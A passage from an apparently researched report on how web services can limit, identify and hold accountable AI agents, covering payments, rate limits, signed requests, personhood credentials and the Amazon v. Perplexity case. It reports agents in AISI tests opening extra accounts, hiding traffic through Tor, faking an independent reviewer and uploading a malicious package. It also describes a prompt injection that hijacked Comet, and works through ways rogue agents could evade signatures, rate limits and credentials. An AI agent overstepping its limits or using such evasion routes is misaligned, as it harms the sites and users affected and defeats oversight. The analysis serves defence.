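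The x402 payment totals greatly overstate genuine outside demand. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million on the blockchain Base over 280 days. In 21% of them, the money went from a wallet to itself or circulated in a closed group. Another 64% were between wallets in the same linked group, which may include the internal bookkeeping of legitimate companies. Genuine outside demand was between $187,861, the amount that demonstrably reached a service in the main catalogue, and $20.3 million.

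In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) of TRM Labs, which analyses blockchain payments, tried to estimate how much of the money came from AI agents. After he removed self-payments and other suspicious flows on three blockchains, $25.6 million remained. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that appeared to come from agents, which is at most about $1.9 million since May 2025. His test may miss agents that pay one service repeatedly, because it treats a constant price as a sign of an ordinary script. Even so, these sums are far too small to show how charging would work as a defence for the wider web. Rival systems are smaller still. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* reports that the Machine Payments Protocol, from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo, handled about $25,000 in its first few weeks in 2026.

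### Does payment keep an agent out or leave a trail?

A charge stops an agent that has no money, unless the agent finds a way around it. The PyPI agent had no money, so it never obtained a paid phone number. But the agents that Galilee and colleagues describe carry a wallet and a budget that a person sets once, so a charge doesn't keep them out.

A charge can limit how much agents use a service. An agent with $5 can open 500 pages at a cent each and then has to stop, whatever it has concluded about its task. This works only if the wallet enforces the budget and the agent can't refill it. The service also receives the money, whereas a hash puzzle only uses electricity. Galilee and colleagues suggest that a nonprofit could let visitors pay to exceed their rate limit and spend the income on the extra capacity.

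They also argue that every payment leaves a receipt that a publisher can use to prove which agent fetched which page, but this overstates what an x402 receipt contains. The ledger shows which wallet paid, but Ling and colleagues stress that it doesn't show who controls that wallet. Hodge adds that registering an agent's owner is voluntary and most users don't do it. The payments are also too small to trigger most value-based checks.

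An investigator might still learn something by tracing where the wallet's money came from. Card payments are easier to trace because a bank or card company can usually link them to a customer, though a stolen card leads to the wrong person.

### A flood and a single upload

A runaway agent would have to complete a million actions to flood a service, but only one to publish a malicious package. The table applies the figures above to both cases. The puzzle estimates assume that each pass has the daily limit of 1,460 requests and that the agent uses the dedicated program for Anubis.

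| Measure | Cost of one upload | Cost of a million requests in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit alone | Nothing | 685 identities |
| Anubis at difficulty 6 | 0.3 seconds of computing | Under 4 minutes of computing, plus 685 addresses |
| Hard reasoning gate | 46 cents | About $315, plus 685 identities |
| One cent per request | 1 cent | $10,000 |

Of the three measures, only charges add up with every request. A site could demand a new puzzle for every page, but people and authorised agents would also have to solve one each time.

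A plain rate limit works better against an ordinary runaway agent than the table suggests. Such an agent usually has only the one account or API key its operator gave it, not 685 identities bought in advance. If a misconfigured price monitor sends 50 requests a second (4.3 million a day), the example limit lets through 1,460 a day, about one in 3,000. The refusals also appear in the operator's records, where somebody may notice them.

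A rate limit works less well if the agent opens more accounts, as the agents in AISI's test could do. Charges may also fail to change an agent's behavior if its operator pays the bill. They then have an effect only if somebody reads the bill or a budget runs out.

These measures do little to stop a single upload. Besides its hourly limits on requests, GitHub generally limits an account to 80 content-creating actions a minute and 500 an hour. The cap covers the website and the API together, so an agent can't escape it by switching between them. But the agent in AISI's test needed only one accepted proposal on GitHub, and the PyPI agent needed only one package, so no cap above zero would have stopped either.

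The exception is a single success that takes many attempts. Suppose an account has a fixed six-digit code, one of a million possibilities. An agent that gets 1,460 guesses a day has a 0.15% chance of finding the code in a day. With 685 identities, it can try every code in a day. A service can prevent this by counting guesses against the account under attack instead of against the visitor, so that new identities bring no extra guesses. But anyone can then lock the owner out by using up the guesses.

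## What does it prove when an agent signs its requests?

A registry that finds a malicious package needs to know whose agent uploaded it, so it can contact the operator and limit the operator's other agents. Agent identity schemes let an agent or its operator prove to a service who sent a request. In one such scheme, Web Bot Auth, automated clients sign their web requests with a cryptographic key.

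*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current draft of Web Bot Auth, proposes signatures because client names and IP addresses don't reliably identify a sender. Shared passwords wouldn't work either, since an agent that might visit any site can't arrange a password with every site.

### How an agent signs an upload

Web Bot Auth uses pairs of matching keys. The operator keeps the private key secret and makes signatures with it. Anyone who has the public key can check a signature but can't make one. For a package upload, the process goes like this:

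1. The operator creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed address on its own domain.
2. The agent's software chooses which parts of the request to sign, adds a creation time and an expiry time, and computes the signature with the private key.
3. The registry reads the operator's address in the request and fetches the key file, unless it has a recent copy.
4. The registry checks that the signature matches the request and hasn't expired.
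5. The registry decides what to do with the request.

A signed request looks roughly like this, with the key's name and the signature shortened:

```http
POST /upload HTTP/1.1
Host: registry.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agents.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "@method" "@path" "signature-agent";key="sig");
  created=1796428800;expires=1796429100;keyid="poqkLG...";tag="web-bot-auth"
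Signature: sig=:YWJj...:
```

- `Signature-Agent` gives the domain where the operator publishes its keys.
- `Signature-Input` lists the signed parts, which here are the registry's name, the type of request (`POST`), the path (`/upload`) and the operator's domain.
- `created` and `expires` are times in seconds. This signature is valid for five minutes.
- `keyid` identifies the key to check against, in case the operator has published several.
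- `Signature` holds the signature itself.

An agent can sign only the site's name and its operator's domain. Anyone who sees such a request, for instance through a compromised proxy, can then reuse the signature for any other request to that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours, which still leaves a long time for reuse.

Even the longer list in the example leaves out the package, so someone who copied the signature could attach it to a different file. The agent can prevent this by also signing a hash of the file, but Meunier and Major don't make this mandatory, because most automated traffic only reads pages. A registry would be wise to require the hash for uploads, and it can do so because the protocol lets a site refuse a request and ask for a signature that covers more.

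Sites can also attribute a request to the wrong operator in step 3. Suppose an attacker publishes a key at their own domain and visits the registry, which stores a copy of the key. They then sign another request with the same key but enter a well-known company's domain as the operator. If the registry looks up keys only by `keyid`, it finds the stored key, accepts the signature and attributes the request to the company. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up keys by domain as well as `keyid`.

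### Who uses it

Web Bot Auth is still a draft. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has adopted it but hasn't yet sent it for final approval. Meunier and Major, who work for Cloudflare and Google, published the current version on 1 September 2026, and it expires in March 2027 unless they renew it.

OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in July 2025, and Cloudflare already checks signatures for sites that use its network. Some deployments still send an older form of the `Signature-Agent` line. But most web requests are unsigned, including those from people's browsers.

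### What a valid signature proves

If the registry's check succeeds, it shows only that someone who holds a key published at agents.example signed the listed parts of the request, and that whoever controls that domain has vouched for the key. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request.

So a developer and a malware author who rent the same company's agent will send the registry equally valid signatures. A hijacked agent's signature is valid too. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla engineer, describes an attack that the browser company Brave demonstrated on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. A user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page, instructions hidden in the page hijacked the agent, and the attacker took over the user's Perplexity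 account. If Comet had signed its requests, it would also have signed the ones it made for the attacker.

Signatures are more useful against runaway agents, because their operators would want to know about the problem. Hugging Face could have learned at once from a signature that the intruding agent was OpenAI's. PyPI would have had someone to contact about the malicious package and might have looked into the other requests from the same signer.

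This works only if the agent can't choose whether to sign. An agent with a command line can write its own requests and leave the signature out. The operator can instead have a separate proxy sign everything that leaves the agent's machine. Because the signature is part of the request, the proxy must be able to read and change encrypted traffic. The agents in AISI's test sent some of their traffic through Tor, where such a proxy couldn't have signed it. The operator would have to block every route around the proxy, and an operator that careful is less likely to have a runaway agent.

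### Schemes that also name the user

A registry may care more about which person sent an agent than which company runs it. Web Bot Auth doesn't cover this. It allows several signatures on one request, and Meunier and Major give the example of Alice, whose agent uses another company's browser. The agent signs the request, then the browser signs both the request and the agent's signature. The site can tell that both took part, but not whether Alice's agent authorised the browser to act for it or what Alice wanted.

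An operator could give each user their own key, but Meunier and Major warn against this because sites could use the key to track that user.

OAuth, the login standard that MCP servers can use, links an agent to a user because the agent's token belongs to the user's account. But each token works at only one service, and the account may be under a false name. A site can identify both the account and the operator by asking for a token and a signature.

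In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues propose two further kinds of identification. Identity binding, which they compare to a licence plate, links an agent to a legally responsible person or company. An agent ID identifies one running agent and can include information such as who is responsible for the agent and whether anyone has certified it.

| Scheme | What it identifies | What a service can do with it |
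|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The domain that publishes the key | Limit or block all agents that sign under that domain |
| OAuth token | A user's account at the service, and what the user allowed | Revoke one agent's access |
| Identity binding | A legally responsible person or company | Hold someone to account, perhaps through the authorities |
| Agent ID | One running agent | Block that agent and report it to its operator |

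Agent IDs would fill a gap in Web Bot Auth. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 agents under one domain and one starts flooding a registry. With only the signature, the registry must limit all 10,000 or none. With an agent ID, it could block that one agent and send the ID to the operator, who could look up the matching session. This would help with the problem Chocron and colleagues describe, where the service and the company hosting the model can't match their records.

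An ID is only as reliable as its issuer. If an agent can get a new ID whenever a site blocks the old one, the scheme is open to a Sybil attack. Binding each ID to a legal identity would make that harder but would also make users easier to track. Personhood credentials are meant to avoid this trade-off by proving that a person is behind the ID without revealing who.

### What if rogue agents don't sign?

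One objection is that rogue agents and criminals won't sign their requests. Meunier and Major don't dispute this. They write that their protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

Supporters can reply that honest agents' signatures help even if nobody else signs. Once most legitimate agents sign, a site can let them through and be much stricter with the remaining automated traffic. This makes sense for an API or an MCP server, where every visitor is software. A registry could refuse unsigned uploads through its API without turning away anyone who uses the website, but unsigned agents could then upload through the website instead.

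Blocking unsigned agents is much harder on a web page because people don't sign their requests either. Meunier and Major say that a site can't learn anything about a sender from a missing signature, not even whether it is a program. The site therefore needs another way to spot agents, such as the traffic analysis that Kang and colleagues tested, and can then block visitors that look automated and haven't signed. The harm depends on how often the detector is wrong. Suppose a site gets 100,000 visits a day from people and 1,000 from unwanted agents, and its detector catches every agent but also flags 1% of the people. The site then blocks 1,000 people along with the 1,000 agents. Signing gets honest agents past this filter but doesn't help people it flags by mistake.

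The objection also understates the problem, since a rogue agent can sign its requests. It needs only a key pair and somewhere to publish the public key. Meunier and Major concede that nothing stops an agent from abandoning one address and setting up another.

New addresses are also cheap. In the earlier example of a rate limit, an agent needed 685 identities to fetch a million pages in a day. The protocol treats each subdomain as a separate identity, so someone who owns a single domain can create all 685 at almost no extra cost. A site could count all subdomains of a domain together, but some hosting companies give thousands of unrelated customers subdomains of the same domain. The protocol also accepts keys published at an ordinary web address, and the publisher doesn't have to own the domain. An agent that can put a file on a free hosting service may therefore be able to produce valid signatures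 without spending anything.

A site that trusted every valid signature would let rogue agents in easily. It should give extra access only to signers it has reason to trust, so it needs a list of them.

### Who keeps the list?

A large site can build its own list. It gives a new signer limited access and raises the limit if the signer behaves well. Web Bot Auth suits this because the signer's address stays the same when its keys change. But it gives sites no way to share their opinions of a signer, so each site would have to judge the signer for itself.

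Most small sites won't do that work. Meunier and Major refer to a companion draft for registries, which are lists of signers that anyone can publish, and for "signature agent cards". A card is a file in which an operator describes itself, its agent's purpose and how many requests to expect. The operator writes its own card, so the card proves no more about good intentions than the signature does. But a site can compare the card with the agent's behaviour. If a card lists ten requests a minute and the agent sends a thousand, either the card is wrong or something has gone wrong with the agent.

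Somebody still has to decide who belongs on a list. Sites can have a company that filters their traffic check signatures, and they will probably let it choose which signers to accept too. A few such companies could then affect competition by deciding which agents can use much of the web.

A programmer can set up signing for a new agent in an afternoon, but the agent has no track record, and it can't build one if sites treat unlisted signers like unsigned traffic. A low initial request limit that rises with good behaviour seems the best compromise, though a patient criminal could register domains early and avoid misusing them until they are needed.

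Open-source agents such as OpenClaw have a worse version of this problem because they run on their users' own computers. If the project shipped one private key with the software, anyone who downloaded it could copy the key. If each user made their own key, sites would see every user as a newcomer and could track them individually. A company that runs its agents on its own servers has neither problem.

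A list also makes the keys on it worth stealing, since a thief who gets a trusted signer's private key is trusted at every site that uses the list. Web Bot Auth has no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. The operator can only remove it from the key file, and each site goes on accepting it until its stored copy expires. If the operator takes *D* days to notice the theft and sites keep copies for up to *C* days, the thief can use the key for as long as

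*D* + *C*

days. In the example key file in the draft, sites may keep a copy for one day. At AISI, the first alert came three days after the first unsanctioned actions. An operator that took as long to notice a theft would give the thief up to four days, most of it because of slow detection rather than the protocol.

### Does an agent have to say that it is one?

Web Bot Auth is voluntary, so a site that wants every agent to declare itself has to rely on the law. Amazon's suit against Perplexity is the leading case so far. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can shop on Amazon from inside a customer's account, and Comet uses the same client name as Google's Chrome. Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist*, dated 31 October 2025, told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Chrome and to identify its agents. Amazon had already tried a technical barrier in August. Perplexity got past it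 within 24 hours with a software update, according to the complaint as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

According to TechCrunch's *Amazon sends legal threats to Perplexity over agentic browsing*, Perplexity argues that an agent working for a user has that user's permissions and needn't identify itself. Educated Guesswork notes that browsers have long imitated each other's names because many sites withhold features from browsers they don't recognise. Chrome's client name includes "Mozilla" and "Safari".

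That is a fair defence of the borrowed name, but it doesn't explain why Comet couldn't have identified itself another way. With Web Bot Auth, an agent can keep the Chrome name, so that pages display properly, and add a signature that identifies its operator.

Perplexity may have had a better reason for not identifying Comet. TechCrunch points out that Amazon has its own shopping bot, Rufus, and could block Comet once it could recognise it. Amazon says it needs to know about agents to protect its customers, and the attack on Comet suggests the risk is real. But Educated Guesswork notes that Amazon also earns money from sponsored products, which an agent can ignore. Both motives are plausible, and requiring agents to identify themselves would serve either one.

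The courts have so far considered a narrower question. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, prohibits unauthorised access to computers. On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken it, because Comet kept entering customers' accounts after Amazon told Perplexity to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon and ordered the company to destroy the data they had collected. The appeals court paused the order during the appeal.

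On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw the order out. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to rule on how the CFAA applies to AI agents. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, sets out the reasoning:

1. The CFAA applies to a person who accesses a computer.
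2. Comet's assistant is a tool and not a person.
3. The users, working through their own computers, were therefore the ones who accessed Amazon, and Perplexity was not.
4. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win its CFAA claim against Perplexity.

The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals. They limited the decision to the meaning of "access" in this law and to the facts before them, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways. The result could differ for an agent that runs on its developer's servers, because then the developer's computers connect to the site.

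On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. It now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

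The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether an agent must declare itself. Amazon's conditions of use require it, and the appeals court noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its users through such terms. But customers are the ones who agreed to those terms, so a customer who sends an undeclared agent may be the one in breach. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, thinks sites need some legal means of keeping out hostile traffic, but that they will claim more control than they need and that people can't study every site's terms before visiting.

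Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, on 20 September without waiting for the courts. Bishop (2026) first reported the block in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details, although Meta says Muse can't see passwords. Amazon might have blocked Muse even if it had identified itself, because Amazon had already asked Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant. An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that such apps should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part.

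TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents. A signature makes an agent easier to block, so if large sites mostly use signatures to turn agents away, fewer operators will want to sign. Many unsigned agents would then belong to ordinary customers, and sites would find it harder to treat unsigned agents as suspicious.

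## Can people prove they are human without saying who they are?

A signature ties an agent only to a domain, and domains are cheap. To limit each person to one account, a registry has to ask for something a person can't easily get more of. Proof of personhood is evidence that a real and distinct human is behind an account. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that provides this evidence without revealing the person's name.

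They rely on two things AI systems can't do, which are passing as a person offline and breaking modern cryptography. An issuer first checks that someone is a person. This doesn't have to happen face to face, because a passport also shows that its holder once went through offline steps to get it. Afterwards, cryptography lets the holder prove the result online. The system has to meet two requirements:

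- Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and the credential expires or has to be renewed.
- The holder has a different pseudonym at each service. Nobody can link the pseudonyms to one another or to the person, even if the issuer and the services pool their records.

### How one credential becomes one account

Suppose a programmer wants to join a registry that allows one account per person. Adler and colleagues leave the design open, but a typical one would work like this:

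1. The programmer shows the issuer a passport, and the issuer checks that it hasn't already given this person a credential.
2. The programmer's phone generates a long random secret, *s*. The issuer signs it without seeing it, and the signed secret is the credential.
3. To register, the phone computes a pseudonym, *P*, from the secret and the registry's name:

*P* = *H*(*s*, *site*)

*H* is a hash function, like the one in Anubis's puzzles.

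4. The phone sends *P* with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that the sender has a secret signed by the issuer and that *P* comes from it.
5. The registry checks the proof and looks for an existing account under *P*.

The same secret and the same site name always give the same pseudonym, so a second attempt to register at that site fails. A different site name gives a pseudonym that looks unrelated. The table shows what each party sees, with made-up pseudonyms.

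| Event | Issuer | Registry | Another site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | The programmer's passport | Nothing | Nothing |
| First account at the registry | Nothing | 7f3a…, which is new | Nothing |
| Second attempt at the registry | Nothing | 7f3a… again | Nothing |
| Account at another site | Nothing | Nothing | c81e…, which is new |

The registry can also ban 7f3a…, and the programmer then can't use the same credential to come back under a new name. Today a banned user often needs only a new email address to return.

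A site can allow more than one account per person. If it allows three, the phone can include a number from 1 to 3 in the hash's input, which gives three unrelated pseudonyms. If the site bans one, it won't know which other two belong to the same person.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single one can shut a person out or dictate terms to everybody. This loosens the limit. With *m* issuers and *a* accounts per credential, one person can open up to

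*m* × *a*

accounts. With five issuers and one account per credential, an agent that needed the 685 identities in the earlier rate-limit example would have to use the credentials of at least 137 people.

The credential itself doesn't reveal who someone is, but sites can still track visitors through their browsers and IP addresses. A dishonest issuer could also enrol people who don't exist, and the proofs would look valid.

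### How can an issuer tell that someone is a person?

The cryptography is the easier part, because it assumes that the issuer got enrolment right. There are four main ways of doing it.

| Method | What the issuer checks | How people can cheat | Who has trouble enrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government documents | A passport, identity card or tax number | Forged, stolen or bought documents | People without papers, including many refugees |
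| Biometrics | A bodily feature that matches no earlier applicant's | Paying other people to enrol | People who live far from a scanner or won't hand over the data |
| Vouching | Statements from existing members | Fake members who vouch for one another | People who don't know any members |
| Device attestation | An approved phone or computer | Buying more devices | People with unsupported or modified devices |

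Government documents reach the most people, but Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Remote checks are easier to fool than in-person ones, because AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a supposed driving licence, and criminals can buy photos of real people holding their passports. Checking documents in person avoids this but costs more.

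World, a project of Sam Altman's company Tools for Humanity, is the best-known biometric system. A device called the Orb scans a person's eyes, and they get a World ID on their phone. World had verified almost 18 million people by April 2026, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026). That is less than 2% of its goal of a billion and about 0.2% of the world's population. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that the app became available in many more countries in October, but Proof of Human, the strongest of its three types of proof, still requires a visit to an Orb.

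The slow growth may have several causes. InternetUA mentions people's reluctance to hand over biometric data, and some countries have investigated World or temporarily banned it. The company was laying off staff in June. In July the World Foundation raised $52 million by selling its WLD cryptocurrency to fund the expansion of World ID on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). Adler and colleagues worry about linking credentials to cryptocurrencies because an issuer with a currency to promote has interests other than enrolling people carefully. Altman also runs OpenAI, and these checks are meant to distinguish people from agents, including OpenAI's.

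A biometric system also gets harder to run as it grows, because it has to compare each new person with everyone already enrolled. If *f* is the chance that two different people match by mistake, a newcomer matches at least one of *n* earlier members with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If *f* were one in a billion, for example, a system with 18 million members would wrongly turn away 1.8% of newcomers, and one with a billion members would turn away 63%. A worldwide system would need a far lower *f*. Requiring a closer match before rejecting someone would spare honest people, but it would also let more cheats enrol twice.

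Vouching requires no identity documents or special hardware, but fraud can grow quickly. If each member may vouch for three newcomers, one dishonest member can add three fake ones, who can add nine more, and the fifth round alone adds 243. Operators can slow this by requiring several members to vouch for each newcomer, but that makes it harder for people with few contacts to join. Nobody has a reliable count of how many people rely on vouching.

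Device attestation is already in wide use. The manufacturer builds a key into each device, and the device uses it to prove which software it is running. Apple introduced Private Access Tokens, which rely on device attestation, across its devices in 2022 (Mozilla, 2026). An Apple device gets a limited batch of single-use tokens, which websites can check without linking the visits. Google abandoned a more intrusive plan, Web Environment Integrity, in 2023. Sites would have learned which browser, operating system and device a visitor was using, and could have refused any browser they didn't recognise.

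Mozilla competes with both companies' browsers, but Mozilla is right that attestation gives manufacturers a say in who can use the web. Attestation is also weak evidence of personhood, because someone with three devices counts as three people, and an agent that operates the browser on an approved computer would presumably get tokens too.

### What do Private Access Control Tokens vouch for?

Many sites can limit bots without knowing that each visitor is a unique person. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* argues that bots do harm through volume, so a site only needs to know that a visitor is within its rate limit and can't easily start again as somebody new. Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) would give sites that assurance. Cloudflare announced the project with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify on 22 June 2026. *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026)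 reported that it was not yet in operation at the end of July.

PACT's designers met at a workshop in London in May. Schlesinger (2026), who works for Google, wrote afterwards that their top priority was to let sites "re-use friction" from one another. If someone has taken the trouble to open an account or pay for a subscription at one site, other sites could rely on that and skip their own checks.

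The technical design appears in a draft by Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*. Suppose a VPN customer (a VPN hides its users' IP addresses) visits an online shop for the first time:

1. The VPN company has already given the customer's browser a few single-use tokens called Endorsements. The draft calls a company that does this an Anchor.
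2. The shop asks for a Credential and lists the Anchors it trusts. The party that sets the limits is called the Moderator, and here it is the shop itself.
3. The browser spends an Endorsement and proves that it came from one of those Anchors, without revealing which.
4. The shop gives the browser a Credential that contains a hidden counter.
5. On each later visit, the browser proves that the counter is high enough. The shop sees only yes or no, raises or lowers the counter, and returns a fresh Credential. To withdraw access, it doesn't return one.

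Even if the VPN company and the shop compare records, they can't match the Endorsement the VPN company issued to the one the shop received. But if the shop trusts only one Anchor, it knows which one the visitor used. And if the browser fetches an Endorsement only when the shop asks for it, the two companies could match the times, so Schlesinger and colleagues advise browsers to collect Endorsements beforehand.

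PACT is further from proof of personhood than Cloudflare's description suggests. Galilee and colleagues write that many sites know the human behind a request from logins, behaviour or purchases, and can vouch for that person. TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026) notes that nobody has explained what "strong knowledge of personhood" will mean in practice. The draft requires much less, since an Anchor may endorse someone after a login or even just a CAPTCHA, and an Endorsement based on a CAPTCHA is no better evidence than the CAPTCHA itself.

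A weak Anchor also limits visitors who use stronger ones, because the shop can't tell which Anchor a new visitor used and has to give them all the same starting allowance. Mozilla concedes that in practice this allowance has to be low enough for the weakest Anchor, though the shop can raise it for visitors who behave well.

PACT also has no one-per-person rule. A person might collect Endorsements from a VPN company, a newspaper and an email provider, and can turn each one into a separate Credential. If a malicious user can make *X* requests before a Moderator withdraws a Credential, and has *E* Endorsements, they can make

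*X* × *E*

requests in total. With 200 requests per Credential and 12 Endorsements, that is 2,400. The limit therefore depends on how few Endorsements each Anchor gives out. A thief who stole an Anchor's key could make as many as they liked.

The critical blog post rud.is (2026) predicts that people will farm tokens and that the remedy will be to tie tokens to approved hardware, which would bring back the main objection to Web Environment Integrity. Farming seems likely, because Endorsements are useful only if they are scarce, and scarcity makes them worth selling. The hardware requirement isn't inevitable, because a Moderator could instead drop an Anchor whose users cause too much abuse. Mozilla proposes encrypted reports that would show each Anchor's overall record without exposing individual users, but the July draft has only a placeholder for the explanation of how those reports would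 work.

A visitor without a suitable Endorsement would face the same checks as today, such as a CAPTCHA or a request to log in. This protects people whom no Anchor knows, but it also means that PACT by itself would not keep out any agent that can already get in. It would keep such agents out only if sites made those checks harder once most people no longer had to pass them.

### A person exists, but who is acting?

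Neither kind of credential shows that its holder is at the keyboard. A personhood credential shows that a person once enrolled, who may since have lent it, sold it, had it stolen or given it to an agent.

A person can easily lend a credential to an AI agent by registering an account with it and then letting the agent use the account. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to do this in bulk if sites don't limit how often a credential can be used. Similar businesses already have human workers solve CAPTCHAs for a fraction of a cent each. A worker who solves one every 30 seconds could open 960 accounts in an eight-hour day. If each site allowed only one account per credential, the same worker could open only one at each site.

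This scarcity would make accounts worth buying. Most people don't want to publish Python packages, so they would lose very little by selling their one PyPI account. A buyer who needed hundreds of accounts would have to find and pay hundreds of sellers. Accounts would probably sell for less where wages are low. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground market for registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year in 2022. The range is very wide, but some people are evidently ready to run such a trade.

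Having to renew a credential makes it less attractive to buy. If the holder has to show their passport again every month, the buyer depends on the seller's continued help. Sellers could also cheat buyers. If the issuer replaces lost credentials, a seller might be able to report theirs lost, cancel the one they sold and sell the replacement.

If malware copies the secret from a phone, the thief can use up the victim's one account at site after site, or get the victim banned. The site can't warn the victim, because it knows only a pseudonym. To cancel stolen credentials, an issuer has to keep some record of which credential belongs to whom, which weakens privacy. Short expiry dates avoid most of that record-keeping but make everyone renew more often.

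An agent with full access to its user's computer may not need to steal the credential, and often the user will want the agent to have it. Adler and colleagues treat this delegation as a benefit. The credential shows that a person is behind the agent, and the site can suspend that person if they don't deal with harm the agent causes. One person's ten agents would all lead back to the same pseudonym, so they couldn't pose as ten rival bidders at an auction.

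In PACT, an agent can carry its user's Credential. Schlesinger and colleagues state that a site can't tell from the Credential alone whether the user or the agent is visiting, and that the user bears the consequences of what the agent does. A site would therefore admit a careful shopping assistant and a runaway agent on the same terms until one of them misbehaved. If the hijacked Comet browser had carried a Credential, its user would have borne the consequences of the attacker's actions.

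The draft also allows a separate pool of Anchors for agents, so that sites can treat them differently. Operators could vouch for their own agents, for example. In IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), another draft, a site learns only that a bot belongs to an authorised set. With Web Bot Auth, by contrast, the site learns the operator's domain. The April version of the IETF draft acknowledges that anonymity prevents sites from keeping lists of good and bad bots or auditing what a particular bot did. Sites can still limit each bot's requests. Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* reports that Cloudflare and Google were exploring hidden counters like PACT's to limit AI agents.

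A site can get better evidence that the person is present by checking when they attempt an important action. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes tools for banks that combine World's credentials with verification of AI agents and liveness checks, which test whether a live person is in front of the camera. Requiring a liveness check before a large transfer would stop an agent that had only borrowed a credential, unless it could fake the video or persuade its user to look into the camera. Requiring one before every small purchase would make an assistant pointless, because the user would have to be present for each purchase they had delegated.

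### What a one-per-person limit still achieves

The agent in AISI's test that proposed malicious code on GitHub opened a second account to pose as an independent reviewer. If GitHub had allowed only one account per personhood credential, the agent would have needed two people's credentials to open both accounts. It had none, so it probably couldn't have opened either. A personal assistant with its owner's credential could still have proposed the malicious code, but without the fake reviewer. The limit also wouldn't have stopped other agents from sharing the assistant's account.

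The limit helps most when the harm depends on volume. Adler and colleagues mention the 2017 US consultation on net neutrality, which received nearly 18 million comments generated by bots. With a limit of one comment per credential, posting them would have required the credentials of millions of people. Publishing a malicious software package takes only one account, so in that case the limit only ensures that a person risks losing the account.

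A rogue agent has no owner to lend it a credential, so it would have to steal one or pay someone for one. That is an obstacle only at sites that offer no easier way in. If PyPI's sign-up page had offered a choice between a CAPTCHA and a credential, the agent there would presumably have chosen the CAPTCHA.

Adler and colleagues argue that credentials could work even if they were voluntary. People with good intentions would want to show that they stand behind their agents, so an agent without a credential would begin to look suspicious. This argument depends on nearly every honest person having a credential. So few people now have a World ID that a site can learn almost nothing about a visitor from the lack of one, and a site that required one would lose nearly all its customers.

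### Asking for a name instead

Know-your-customer checks require customers to give up their anonymity. The company usually checks the customer's name against an official document, and may compare the photo with a selfie or a video. It then knows whom to contact when something goes wrong, which is a large advantage over a personhood credential. Adler and colleagues point out that someone harmed by an agent can sue the person behind it only if that person is identifiable, and the credential alone doesn't identify them.

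Banks and payment companies have gone furthest in checking identity. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes banks as a chokepoint, because almost everyone who holds or moves ordinary money has to go through one. US rules require financial institutions to identify their customers and use that knowledge to halt dangerous payments. An agent with no legal identity can't properly open an account, so it has to use a person's account or fake a human identity.

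In early 2025, the models tested in RepliBench still struggled with know-your-customer (KYC) identity checks. That result is less reassuring now because many remote checks rely on selfies and document photos, which AI tools can forge. Companies are better protected if they require an in-person visit or verify the document with the authority that issued it.

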